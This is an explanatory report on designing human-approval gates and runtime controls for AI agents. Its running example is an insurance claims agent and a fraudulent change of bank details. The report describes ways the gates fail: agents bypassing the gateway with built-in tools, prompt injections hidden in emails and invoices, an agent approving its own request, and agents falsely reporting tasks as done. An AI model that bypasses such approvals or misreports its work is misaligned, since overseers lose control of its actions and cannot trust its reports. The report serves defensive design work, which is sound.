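Kodathala tested two agent runtimes in which the agents' built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web stayed on alongside the gateway. The models carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep the secrets on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no credential to use.

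The hard part is finding every credential. The PocketOS token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it had authority over Railway's entire API. The founder says he did not know this. The insurer should list everything that can change bank details, including the keys used by overnight jobs and old administrator accounts. It should revoke those nobody needs and replace any that the agent's machine has ever held, because copies may survive in logs or backups.

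New credentials are also a problem, because an agent that can open an account with an outside service may receive a key that the gateway has never held. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring separate authorisation before an account or credential created by a provider becomes active. A simpler precaution is to require approval for opening accounts and have the provider send any new key to the gateway.

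The reviewer's credentials should also be kept out of the agent's reach. Vuppala points out that an approval means nothing if the agent can click the approve button itself. This could happen if a supervisor approves requests in a browser that an agent also controls. For high-risk requests, he suggests requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on a person's device) or a biometric check.

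### Agents that write code

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools instead of requesting them one at a time. Suppose the claims agent writes this after a hailstorm:

```
for claim in hail_claims:
    refund(claim, 150, account_on_file(claim))
```

The word `refund` appears only once in the program, but the program could make 80 payments. A scan of the text would find the refund tool but would not show how many payments the program will make or which accounts will receive them. A scan can also miss a tool call if the program works out the tool's name only while it runs.

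The gate should therefore check each call as the program makes it, when the arguments have real values. The program should run in an environment with no credentials and with network access only to the gateway. Scanning the program beforehand is still useful because it can stop a bad program before any of its calls take effect.

### IBM's CUGA

CUGA scans code in this way. Shlomov and colleagues describe five checkpoints in its policy system:

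1. Intent Guard checks the user's request before the agent starts planning, and can end the run.
2. Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt for certain kinds of task.
3. Tool Guide adds warnings and advice to the descriptions of tools.
4. Tool Approval scans the code that the agent has written and pauses the run if it finds a sensitive tool.
5. Output Formatter puts the final answer into a required format.

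Only Intent Guard and Tool Approval can stop an action. Intent Guard checks the wording of a request, first by looking for keywords and then by comparing the request's meaning with stored policies. If several policies match, a language model chooses among them.

The staged demonstration described earlier assumes that a reworded deletion request gets past Intent Guard. Tool Approval still catches it, because it ignores the wording of the request and looks for tools in the code.

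In a real deployment, developers can set Tool Approval to approve automatically, which removes the protection. The confirmation has to come from someone other than the person who typed the request, because in this scenario that person wants the deletion to go ahead.

Shlomov and colleagues evaluated the policy system on two benchmarks with three models. OAK has 27 customer-care tasks from health insurance, and BPO has 26 back-office tasks. They ran each setting several times and measured the share of tasks the agent completed correctly.

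| Benchmark and model | Success without policies | Success with policies | Gain in points | Tokens without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK, GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 25 | 26,200 → 40,000 |
| OAK, GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 26 | 28,200 → 44,000 |
| OAK, Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 15 | 44,000 → 85,000 |
| BPO, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 33.1 | 3.7m → 6.6m |
| BPO, GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 37.7 | 2.7m → 8.8m |
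| BPO, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 18.5 | 6.2m → 9.0m |

These gains in task completion are large, although the policies also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 45% to 226%. The measurements do not cover how many harmful calls the agent attempted or how many the approval step stopped.

The rise from 46% to 78% with five policies, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate experiment on BPO with GPT-OSS-120B. The main text describes one of the five policies as an Intent Guard, but the appendix lists four Playbooks and one Tool Guide, with no Tool Approval among them. Over three runs, 15 of the 25 extra passes came from five tasks with requests that no available tool could fulfill. The agent had a Playbook instructing it to say so. The staged demonstration is still the only evidence that Tool Approval prevents harm.

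### Agents that start other agents

When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second may have more authority than the user gave the first. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with its own valid credential. They find a related weakness in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents, where one agent calls another under permissions attached to its role rather than a narrower version of what the user authorised.

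The remedy is to narrow authority at each handover. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that gives every agent its own identity. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the smaller task, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against the token. If someone cancels a token, all the tokens issued from it stop working too.

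For the claims agent, a helper that reads garage invoices might get a 30-minute token for 12 files. If one of the invoices contained an instruction to pay somebody, the helper could propose the payment, but the token would not authorize it. The gateway should also count every helper's calls towards the same running totals.

A gateway can count only the sub-agents it has a record of. Version 0.1 of the Agent Control Standard, from the security organisation OWASP, includes signals for when a sub-agent starts and stops, according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. A gateway could use these signals to register each sub-agent and refuse calls from any agent it has not registered.

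### What the gate should do when it fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection or wait for a supervisor who is unavailable. In each case it should refuse the action, which engineers call failing closed. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), for instance, a gateway denies an action if it cannot reach the store where it records evidence.

Refusing calls during an outage delays work, but the delay is usually tolerable. If the claims agent spreads its 2,000 calls over an eight-hour day, an hour's outage would block about 250 of them. Two or three would be large payouts or changes of bank details, which can wait an hour. The insurer might let the agent continue reading claim files during the outage, provided that the masking of personal data still works.

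Smaller faults should also block the action. If the payment system does not return the account on file, the gateway should hold the refund because it cannot confirm that the money is going to the right place. If the gateway does not reply, the harness should treat that as a refusal.

Some checks deliberately let the agent act without passing them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check in the harness that sends doubtful tool calls back to the model for revision. For calls that change data, it asks for at most two revisions, then runs the next proposal without checking it. This makes sense for a system meant to help agents finish more tasks, because a mistaken check cannot block the agent forever. An approval gate with the same limit would let a fraudulent change of bank details through on the third attempt.

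The agent must also be able to recognise a refusal. Kodathala's gateway returns a refusal as an error, so the harness cannot mistake it for a result. If the claims agent received an empty reply instead, it might tell Ms Hughes that her new account was in place. The error should indicate whether a rule or a fault caused the refusal, so that the agent can retry after an outage and does not keep resubmitting a call that the rules will never allow.

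## Pausing the agent, recording the approval and resuming

When the gate holds a change of bank details, the supervisor may need two hours to reach the claimant by phone. During that time, the insurer's software has to store the proposed change and record that the decision is pending. If the supervisor approves, the software has to make exactly that change, and only once. Programmers usually build this as a state machine, which is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them.

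### The states of a request

| State | What has happened | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has emitted a tool call, and a rule requires approval | Saved |
| Saved | The gate has stored the call, and the harness has stored the agent's run | Pending |
| Pending | A supervisor has received the approval request | Approved, edited, rejected or expired |
| Approved | The supervisor has accepted the call as shown | Executing or expired |
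| Edited | The supervisor has changed the call and accepted the new version | Executing or expired |
| Rejected | The supervisor has refused | Nothing |
| Expired | The time limit has passed | Nothing |
| Executing | The gate has used up the approval and sent the call | Executed or uncertain |
| Executed | The target system has confirmed the action | Nothing |
| Uncertain | The target system has not answered | Executed, or back to a person |

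The gate should save the call before it notifies anyone. If it notified the supervisor first and crashed before saving the call, the supervisor could approve a request that no longer exists.

A request should change state only if it is still in the expected state. If an approval arrives a second after the deadline, the request has already expired, so the gate does not act on the approval and notifies the supervisor of the reason.

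Editing lets a supervisor correct a payout from £6,400 to £4,600 without restarting the agent. The gate should rerun its rules on the edited call, because a typing mistake could change the amount to £64,000, which may need approval from someone more senior.

The result the agent receives should distinguish a rejection from an expiry. The agent should drop the action after a rejection, but it can reasonably propose the action again after an expiry, because nobody decided against it.

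### Saving the run

A checkpoint is the agent's saved state. For the claims agent, it would contain the conversation so far, the pending tool call with its identifier, and the agent's position in any larger workflow. Without a checkpoint, the agent's process has to keep running while it waits for approval, and a routine server restart would erase that state.

Current frameworks let the process end while a run waits for approval. In an example from OpenAI, the program writes the paused run to a file and loads it later, possibly in a different process. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* describes a similar arrangement in locus, the company's agent framework, where a click in a browser or a link in an email can restart the run. Cloudflare lets a run wait for months or longer without keeping an agent running.

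Pausing an agent for human approval and then resuming it seems to work well. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how agent frameworks save and resume runs. In the three that can pause this way, Khan killed the process during the wait. The pending request survived in all three, and the approved action then ran once.

A checkpoint needs the same protection as a claim file because it contains much of the same data. The insurer also has to control who can write to it. In OpenAI's example, the program loads the run state from the checkpoint file and then records the person's approval in that state. If the agent had a tool that could write to the file, a misled agent might alter the pending call or the decision. The gate should therefore keep its own copy of both in a database that the agent's account cannot change, and use the checkpoint only to continue the conversation.

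### When nobody answers

The gate should treat an unanswered request as a refusal, as it should any other failure, but developers often have to set the time limit themselves. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for running an agent as a graph of steps, waits indefinitely by default. Cloudflare's example waits seven days, then reports that it is escalating the request to a manager and stops the run with an error. A second example schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24.

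The insurer needs a separate limit on how long an approval stays valid. A request can reasonably wait a day for a decision, but an approval given in the morning should not still work that night. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, argues that five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than permission that stays with a user all afternoon. Five minutes would be enough for the claims agent, because the gate can act within seconds of the supervisor's decision. If the payment system is down for an hour, the approval lapses and the supervisor has to review the request again, which adds little work when only 20 calls a day need approval.

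### Several requests at once

An agent may propose several sensitive calls in one reply, such as payouts to two garages. The software then has to match each approval or rejection to the right call.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, collects all the approval requests before it pauses the run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that requests from a nested agent also appear on the outer run, so the developer can find them all in one place. Strands Agents, another toolkit, attaches each answer to the identifier of its request, according to its guide *Human in the Loop*.

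LangGraph also matches answers to questions by identifier when several branches of the graph pause together. Within a single step, it matches them by order, so LangChain warns developers not to skip a question conditionally. Suppose a step asks a supervisor whether to change Ms Hughes's bank details, and then whether to pay her £6,400. The supervisor approves the change, but a colleague updates the account by hand before the step resumes. If the step's code then skips the first question, LangGraph applies the "yes" to the payment. Putting each question in its own step avoids this.

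### What runs again when the agent resumes

Frameworks differ in how much work they repeat when an agent resumes. The table compares LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK with Eino, as CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual describes it.

| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Eino |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pauses the run | Code inside a step calls an interrupt function | The agent calls a tool that the developer marked as needing approval | A step returns a special error |
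| How the program finds the saved run | By a thread identifier | It loads the saved run state | By a checkpoint identifier |
| What runs again | The paused step, from its first line | The approval check, which now has an answer | The paused step, without its original input unless the developer saved it |

Restarting a step from its first line can repeat actions taken before the pause. If the step emails Ms Hughes to acknowledge her request and then pauses, it emails her again when it resumes. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step.

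A worse problem arises if the step calls the model to produce the tool call and then pauses. When the agent resumes, the model runs again and may produce a different call, perhaps because a new email has arrived. The supervisor's approval would then apply to a call that nobody has seen. The developer should run the model in an earlier step, whose result the checkpoint preserves, and the gate should compare the final call with the approved one.

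Oracle's example has a different weakness. The model requests approval by calling a special tool, but only an instruction in the prompt makes it do so. The model always has access to the tool that submits the purchase order. Moving the pause into that tool would make approval mandatory before an order is submitted.

Khan let one step of a CrewAI run finish, made the next one crash, and restored the run from a checkpoint. CrewAI ran the finished step again, although its developers state in the documentation that restoring a checkpoint resumes "without re-running completed work". If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice. The saved state looked correct afterwards because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the beginning, so only an outside record showed the duplicate.

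Khan found that LangGraph did not repeat finished tasks after an approval pause but did repeat them after a crash, even when the database already held their results. He tested the versions current in July 2026, and newer ones have been released since. He has not yet published his test code, so others cannot easily check the results. Still, a builder would be wise to assume that any step may run twice.

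### Running an approved action once

An approved action can run twice if two processes act on the same approval. Suppose the supervisor's browser sends the approval twice, and a different server picks up each copy. Both servers load the checkpoint, find the approval and pay £6,400 each.

Khan tested this in LangGraph with two to 16 processes and two kinds of database. When 16 processes started together, one approval produced 16 actions in each of the ten repetitions on each database. Over 400 runs, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. Another process can repeat the approved step for roughly as long as the step takes to run, so a two-second wait for a payment system leaves about two seconds in which a repeat can start.

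The remedy is to make each process claim the approval before it acts. In a database, the claim can be a single command:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET    state = 'executing'
WHERE  id = 'R-5093'
  AND  state = 'approved'
  AND  valid_until > now()
```

The first server continues because its command changes one row, while the second stops because its command changes no rows. Khan built a claim of this kind for LangGraph. In all ten repetitions on each database, it let one process through and blocked the others before the approved step ran.

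A lost reply can also lead to a duplicate payment. Suppose the gate sends the payment and receives no reply for 30 seconds. The payment may have failed, may have succeeded without the confirmation getting back, or may still be on its way. Checking the account history before retrying doesn't rule out a duplicate, because a late payment won't show up there yet. If the gate sends the payment again and the first one then arrives, Ms Hughes receives both, £12,800 in total.

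In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services with faults of this kind. When only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. Li also proves that checking cannot rule out duplication in this second case unless the caller knows the longest possible delay.

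The standard solution is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to an action. The target system runs the action once for each key and returns the original result for any repeat. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The 28% depends on the faults Li chose to inject, so it does not predict how often a real insurer would pay twice, but the comparison is convincing evidence that keys reduce duplicates.

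The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. The gate should therefore attach the key itself. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) derives the key from the approval record, so every retry under one approval carries the same key and a new approval produces a new one. The insurer also should not rely on the agent to report duplicates, because Li's agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

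Some target systems do not accept keys. For these systems, an approval should count as used up even if the tool then fails, as it does in *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do. After a failure, the gate should mark the request as uncertain, and a person should find out what happened before anyone approves another attempt.

### Tying the approval to one exact action

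So far the approval has been a "yes" attached to a request number. It also has to be attached to the details. For a change of Ms Hughes's bank details, the gate might save this:

```
request          R-5093
action           change_bank_details
claim            C-20817
payee            Maria Hughes
current account  ending 4417
new account      ending 9082
rules            version 31
uses allowed     1
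```

The gate should build the supervisor's screen from the real record, which would contain the full account numbers. If the agent wrote the description instead, the screen might read "routine update requested by claimant" while the call sent the money somewhere else. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, recommends taking the critical details from the same structured description that the executing service will enforce. The agent can still explain its reasons in a separate box.

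The gate then calculates a hash of the record, a short code computed from its contents. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash. Just before execution, the gate calculates the hash again from the call it is about to run and blocks the call if the two hashes differ. Before calculating either hash, the gate has to put the fields in a fixed order, or a harmless difference in formatting would also block the call.

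The hash must cover the real values. The model's tool call contains the placeholder `[ACCOUNT_1]`, and if the redaction gate later assigned that placeholder to a different account, a hash of the masked text would stay the same.

A matching hash proves that the details are the same, but the approval may still be out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor before the payment goes out. The invoice has not changed, but the company no longer wants to pay it. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the task, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

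LangChain similarly advises developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. The insurer should check that the claim is still open, that nobody has blocked the payee, and that the payment still fits within the running totals. It should choose these facts carefully, because if every new note in the claim file cancelled the approval, supervisors would approve the same change repeatedly for no benefit.

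Even a check made one second before an action can be out of date by the time the action happens. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this problem in *Mind the Gap*, using 66 tasks in which an agent checks something and then acts on it. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with the weakness from 12% to 8%. One countermeasure merges the check and the action into a single tool. A payment system can do the same thing more strictly by accepting a conditional instruction, such as "change the account to 9082 only if it is still 4417".

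The target system may also do more than the approved call describes. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, marking an invoice as paid triggers an automatic database rule, which adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the person approved, and reverses it all if they differ. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change without blocking any correct ones. The method relies on the database being able to hold a change before making it final, so it would not help with an email or a bank transfer, which cannot be sent provisionally.

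### The European payment rule

Banks in the EU already have to tie approvals to details in this way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for confirming remote electronic payments, and its requirement for "dynamic linking" is in Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. It has four parts:

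- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code that confirms the payment must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the payment provider accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation does not prescribe a technical method. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. The payments to the 12 garages after the hailstorm would therefore need one code, specific to the £9,300 total and those 12 garages. An insurer could also include each garage's amount, because otherwise money could be shifted between garages without changing the total.

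The regulation covers payments that a payer confirms and was not written for agents. A change of bank details has no amount, so the insurer has to choose which fields to link to the approval. But the rule shows that linking an approval to exact details is practical for ordinary payments, and its fourth part is a good requirement for any approval gate.

### What a passkey or biometric check proves

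A passkey helps to show who approved. It does less to show what they approved.

Gervais, who runs a consultancy, separates several claims that companies often lump together as "human-approved". In WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, the user presence test shows that somebody interacted with the device, typically by touching it. In the user verification test, the device checks a PIN, password or biometric, but the result alone does not show which one the person used. Neither test checks whether a living person supplied the biometric sample. That requires a liveness check and a camera or sensor that an attacker cannot feed with a recording.

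Even a perfect biometric match doesn't show what the person intended. A laptop camera can recognise a supervisor's face while she is reading something else, so guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, require a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, when a front-facing camera is used for recognition. Tapping the button shows that she meant to identify herself, but not that she agreed to a change of bank details.

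The gate can tie each approval to a specific request by using a passkey, which signs a fresh challenge from the server. If the gate issues a separate challenge for each request and stores the request's hash with it, a signature for one request cannot be used to approve another. The supervisor's device still cannot prove that the screen showed the right account number, so the insurer has to trust the software that controls the display.

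NIST requires a backup method for people who cannot use biometrics. If that backup were a link in an email, anyone who could read the supervisor's email could approve a payout. A PIN on a registered device would be better.

### The four conditions in *Guarded Commits*

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine many of these checks in one design. It relies on credential confinement, with a component called the adapter in the gateway's role. A ledger that nobody can rewrite stores each decision together with the evidence the reviewer saw. The adapter acts only if all four of these conditions hold:

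1. **The run passed the right approval step.** The software keeps a record of the steps the run took, and the model cannot write to it. The path must be one that the plan allows, and it must include the kind of approval that the path requires.
2. **The rules match.** The reviewer decided under the same version of the rules, and the same earlier entries in the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
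3. **The action is the approved one.** Its hash matches the hash in the decision. If the reviewer edited it, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter runs the result.
4. **Any shortcut is valid.** If the system reused an earlier decision, the circumstances must match, the earlier reviewer must still have the authority, and the system must write a new record. If an automatic rule made the decision, its own checks must have passed.

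In Ms Hughes's case, the first condition would stop a change that reached the payment system without going through a supervisor, and the third would stop a change to a different account.

The four conditions fix the rules and the evidence in place, which is useful for an auditor, but they do not make the adapter recheck the claim. If the fraud team blocked Ms Hughes's claim after the supervisor's approval, all four could still hold. An insurer would need to add the check of current facts that Zhang and colleagues describe.

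The evidence for the design is limited. The researchers generated 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of step, or a step that covered only some of the paths. Their checker accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is a good test of one algorithm, but the researchers chose the faults themselves.

They also converted 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions into the ledger's format. In the 252,386 records that included the reviewed content, replaying the record reproduced the content's hash every time. The records can therefore be rebuilt, but none contained proof of the reviewer's authority, and no agent was trying to get past a gate.

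The ledger helped the researchers trace one failure to an automatic rule that skipped review for some translations that looked low-risk. The rule's decisions differed from the recorded human ones in about 63% of the cases it added.

The paper does not compare the design with an approval system in real use, such as the one on GitHub. It also assumes that the adapter, the ledger, the plan checker and the transaction manager can all be trusted, and an attacker who controls any one of them defeats the guarantee. The design handles one decision-maker per gate, so it cannot yet require two people to agree. A valid record shows only that somebody with authority approved the action, and that person may still have been wrong.

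### An account number that changes after approval

Suppose Ms Hughes really had sent the email asking for new bank details, and £6,400 was waiting to go out. After approval, the insurer's harness sends the call to the gate again, as a framework that restarts the paused step would.

1. At 2pm the agent proposes a change to the account ending 9082. The gate looks up the real number behind the placeholder, reads the current account from the payment system, and saves the request with its hash. The harness saves a checkpoint and the agent's process ends.
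2. At 2.35pm a second email arrives in Ms Hughes's name. It "corrects" the account to one ending 3356.
3. At 2.40pm the supervisor, who has not seen the second email, phones Ms Hughes on her recorded number. Ms Hughes reads out the number ending 9082, which matches the screen. The supervisor approves with a passkey, and the approval is valid for five minutes and one use.
4. The harness resumes the agent. The step starts again from its first line, so the model reads both emails and produces a call with the account ending 3356, under the approved request's number.
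5. The gate calculates the hash from the real values and finds that it does not match. It refuses the call, cancels the approval, and sends the supervisor a new request that shows both numbers and the time of the second email.
6. The supervisor phones again. Ms Hughes sent only the first email. The supervisor rejects the new request, and the agent submits a fresh one for 9082, which she approves.
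7. The gate claims the approval, confirms that the claim is still open with no block on the payee, and tells the payment system to replace the account only if it still ends in 4417. No reply arrives. The gate sends the instruction again with the same idempotency key, and the payment system returns its original confirmation.

The gate could also have run its own saved copy of the call at step 4, ignoring whatever the agent sent after the approval. The account would then have changed to 9082 at 2.40pm, and the number ending 3356 would have reached the supervisor as a separate request.

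## Whether reviewers catch dangerous requests, and how to help them

The checks on an approved call ensure that the insurer's software does exactly what the supervisor agreed to, but they don't help if she agrees to the wrong thing. In Ms Hughes's case, the supervisor compared two email addresses and made a phone call. She could instead have glanced at the screen and clicked "approve". Builders worry most about approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention after seeing many requests, most of them harmless.

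### The 1,053-tester study

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous requests. Anthropic ran it before changing the default in Claude Code from asking the user to asking an automated reviewer, a model that judges each proposed action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

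The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Anthropic reports the figures 800 and 6, and the other two counts are calculated by subtraction.

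Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who click fastest, that difference may explain part of the gap.

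The results also call for caution because the company was testing its own product and used them to justify a change to it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command could not have damaged their own projects. A developer protecting her employer's live database might well check commands more carefully. The sample of 1,053 people was large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way.

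An insurer should therefore treat the 13.6% figure as a sign of how badly human review can go, not as an estimate of how its own supervisors would perform. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same announcement, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%.

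That may be right, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 requests and ten of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the wrong ones approves about 999, and one who never reads anything approves all 1,000. These rates are within one percentage point of each other, so telling the reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were wrong. The planted commands were known to be wrong, which makes them much better evidence than the 97%.

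Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they engage more with a description of the work ahead than with a single command. But they may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

### Browser warnings and phone permissions

Researchers studied the same problem in web browsers and phones long before AI agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about SSL, which secures the connection to a website, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013),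 the researchers said Chrome's SSL figure could mean either that users were ignoring valid warnings or that Chrome was showing them too many invalid ones.

In most categories, most people heeded the warning. These measurements don't support the claim in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. The difference between the two browsers suggests that design matters, although their users may also differ. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, the researchers advised designers to limit the number of warnings.

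People paid far less attention to phone permissions. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, studied whether people read the permissions Android listed when they installed an app. In the laboratory, 17% of participants looked at the list and 42% did not know it existed, according to slides by one of the researchers, Egelman (2012).

A browser warning usually appears because something looks wrong, while an approval request appears for every action of a certain kind, and nearly all of those actions are fine. An approval request is therefore more like the Android permission list than a malware warning, and the advice to show fewer of them applies well. The percentages don't apply, because phone users wanted an app and nobody paid them to read permissions, whereas checking requests is part of a claims supervisor's job.

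### People overseeing agents

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people monitored automation less when it was reliable. It also reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions.

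Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

Carelessness explains only some of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the supplied checks, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task, the code that totalled a member's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Reviewers need to know which check would expose the mistake, and they can't learn that from an instruction to review carefully.

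An obvious failure made people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden fault came immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they give some reason to doubt that a supervisor who catches a fraud will still be especially alert a few days later.

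Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people working with an agent that an attacker had compromised would notice anything odd. The 303 participants did tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Of those who saw a warning notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes.

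The interrupting alerts helped most where the facts were easy to check. In a search task, 50% of participants noticed the attack with the alert, compared with 9.8% with the notice. In an email task, only 15% noticed it with the alert, compared with 9.3% with the notice. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

In two other experiments, participants only had to approve or reject actions. In one condition of Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without software backgrounds judged all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport, which nobody had requested either.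 Participants seem to have judged actions more by whether they looked harmful than by whether the user had authorised them.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They caught between 45% and 76% of the unsafe requests, depending on the screen they used.

| Study | What participants were doing | How often something was wrong | Share caught |
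|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Everyday and professional tasks | In every task | 8.6% to 25.0% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Coding | A hidden fault in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan | Approving actions | Seven of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Approving actions | Six of 12 actions | 45.0% to 75.8% |

People caught the most when reviewing was their only job, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Bad requests were also common in both of those experiments, which constantly reminded participants to look for them. Reviewing is the claims supervisor's job too, but perhaps only one in 100 of the requests she sees is wrong. None of the five studies tested that combination, so the insurer would have to run its own test.

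### What an approval request should show

Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, each with 20 volunteers.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
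| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then requests permission to send that file. The user already allows the agent to email the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. The fourth screen displays the user's restriction verbatim at the top and, just above the buttons, a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

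Most of the improvement came from showing volunteers the exact arguments and the original instructions. A statement of the consequence is easy to add and probably helps, but the further drop in unsafe approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be chance. After adjustment the difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about four. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer safe requests as the screens became more informative. Where the violation depended on several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

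Exact arguments help only if the reviewer can tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of damage by agents and links 31 of them to prompts that displayed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. "Set account for C-20817 to the one ending 9082" also omits the effect, since it leaves out whose money will move.

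For Ms Hughes's bank details, a good request would have five parts:

| Part | What the supervisor sees | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Maria Hughes, claim C-20817 | Claims system |
| Current state | Payments go to the account ending 4417, and £6,400 is due | Payment system |
| Exact change | Payments will go to the account ending 9082 | The saved call, with real values |
| Reason | The email, its sender's address and the address on file, followed by the agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's | Email server, claims system and agent |
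| Way to undo | Staff can restore the old account until the payment leaves; after that, the money may be lost | Text that the insurer wrote for this kind of action |

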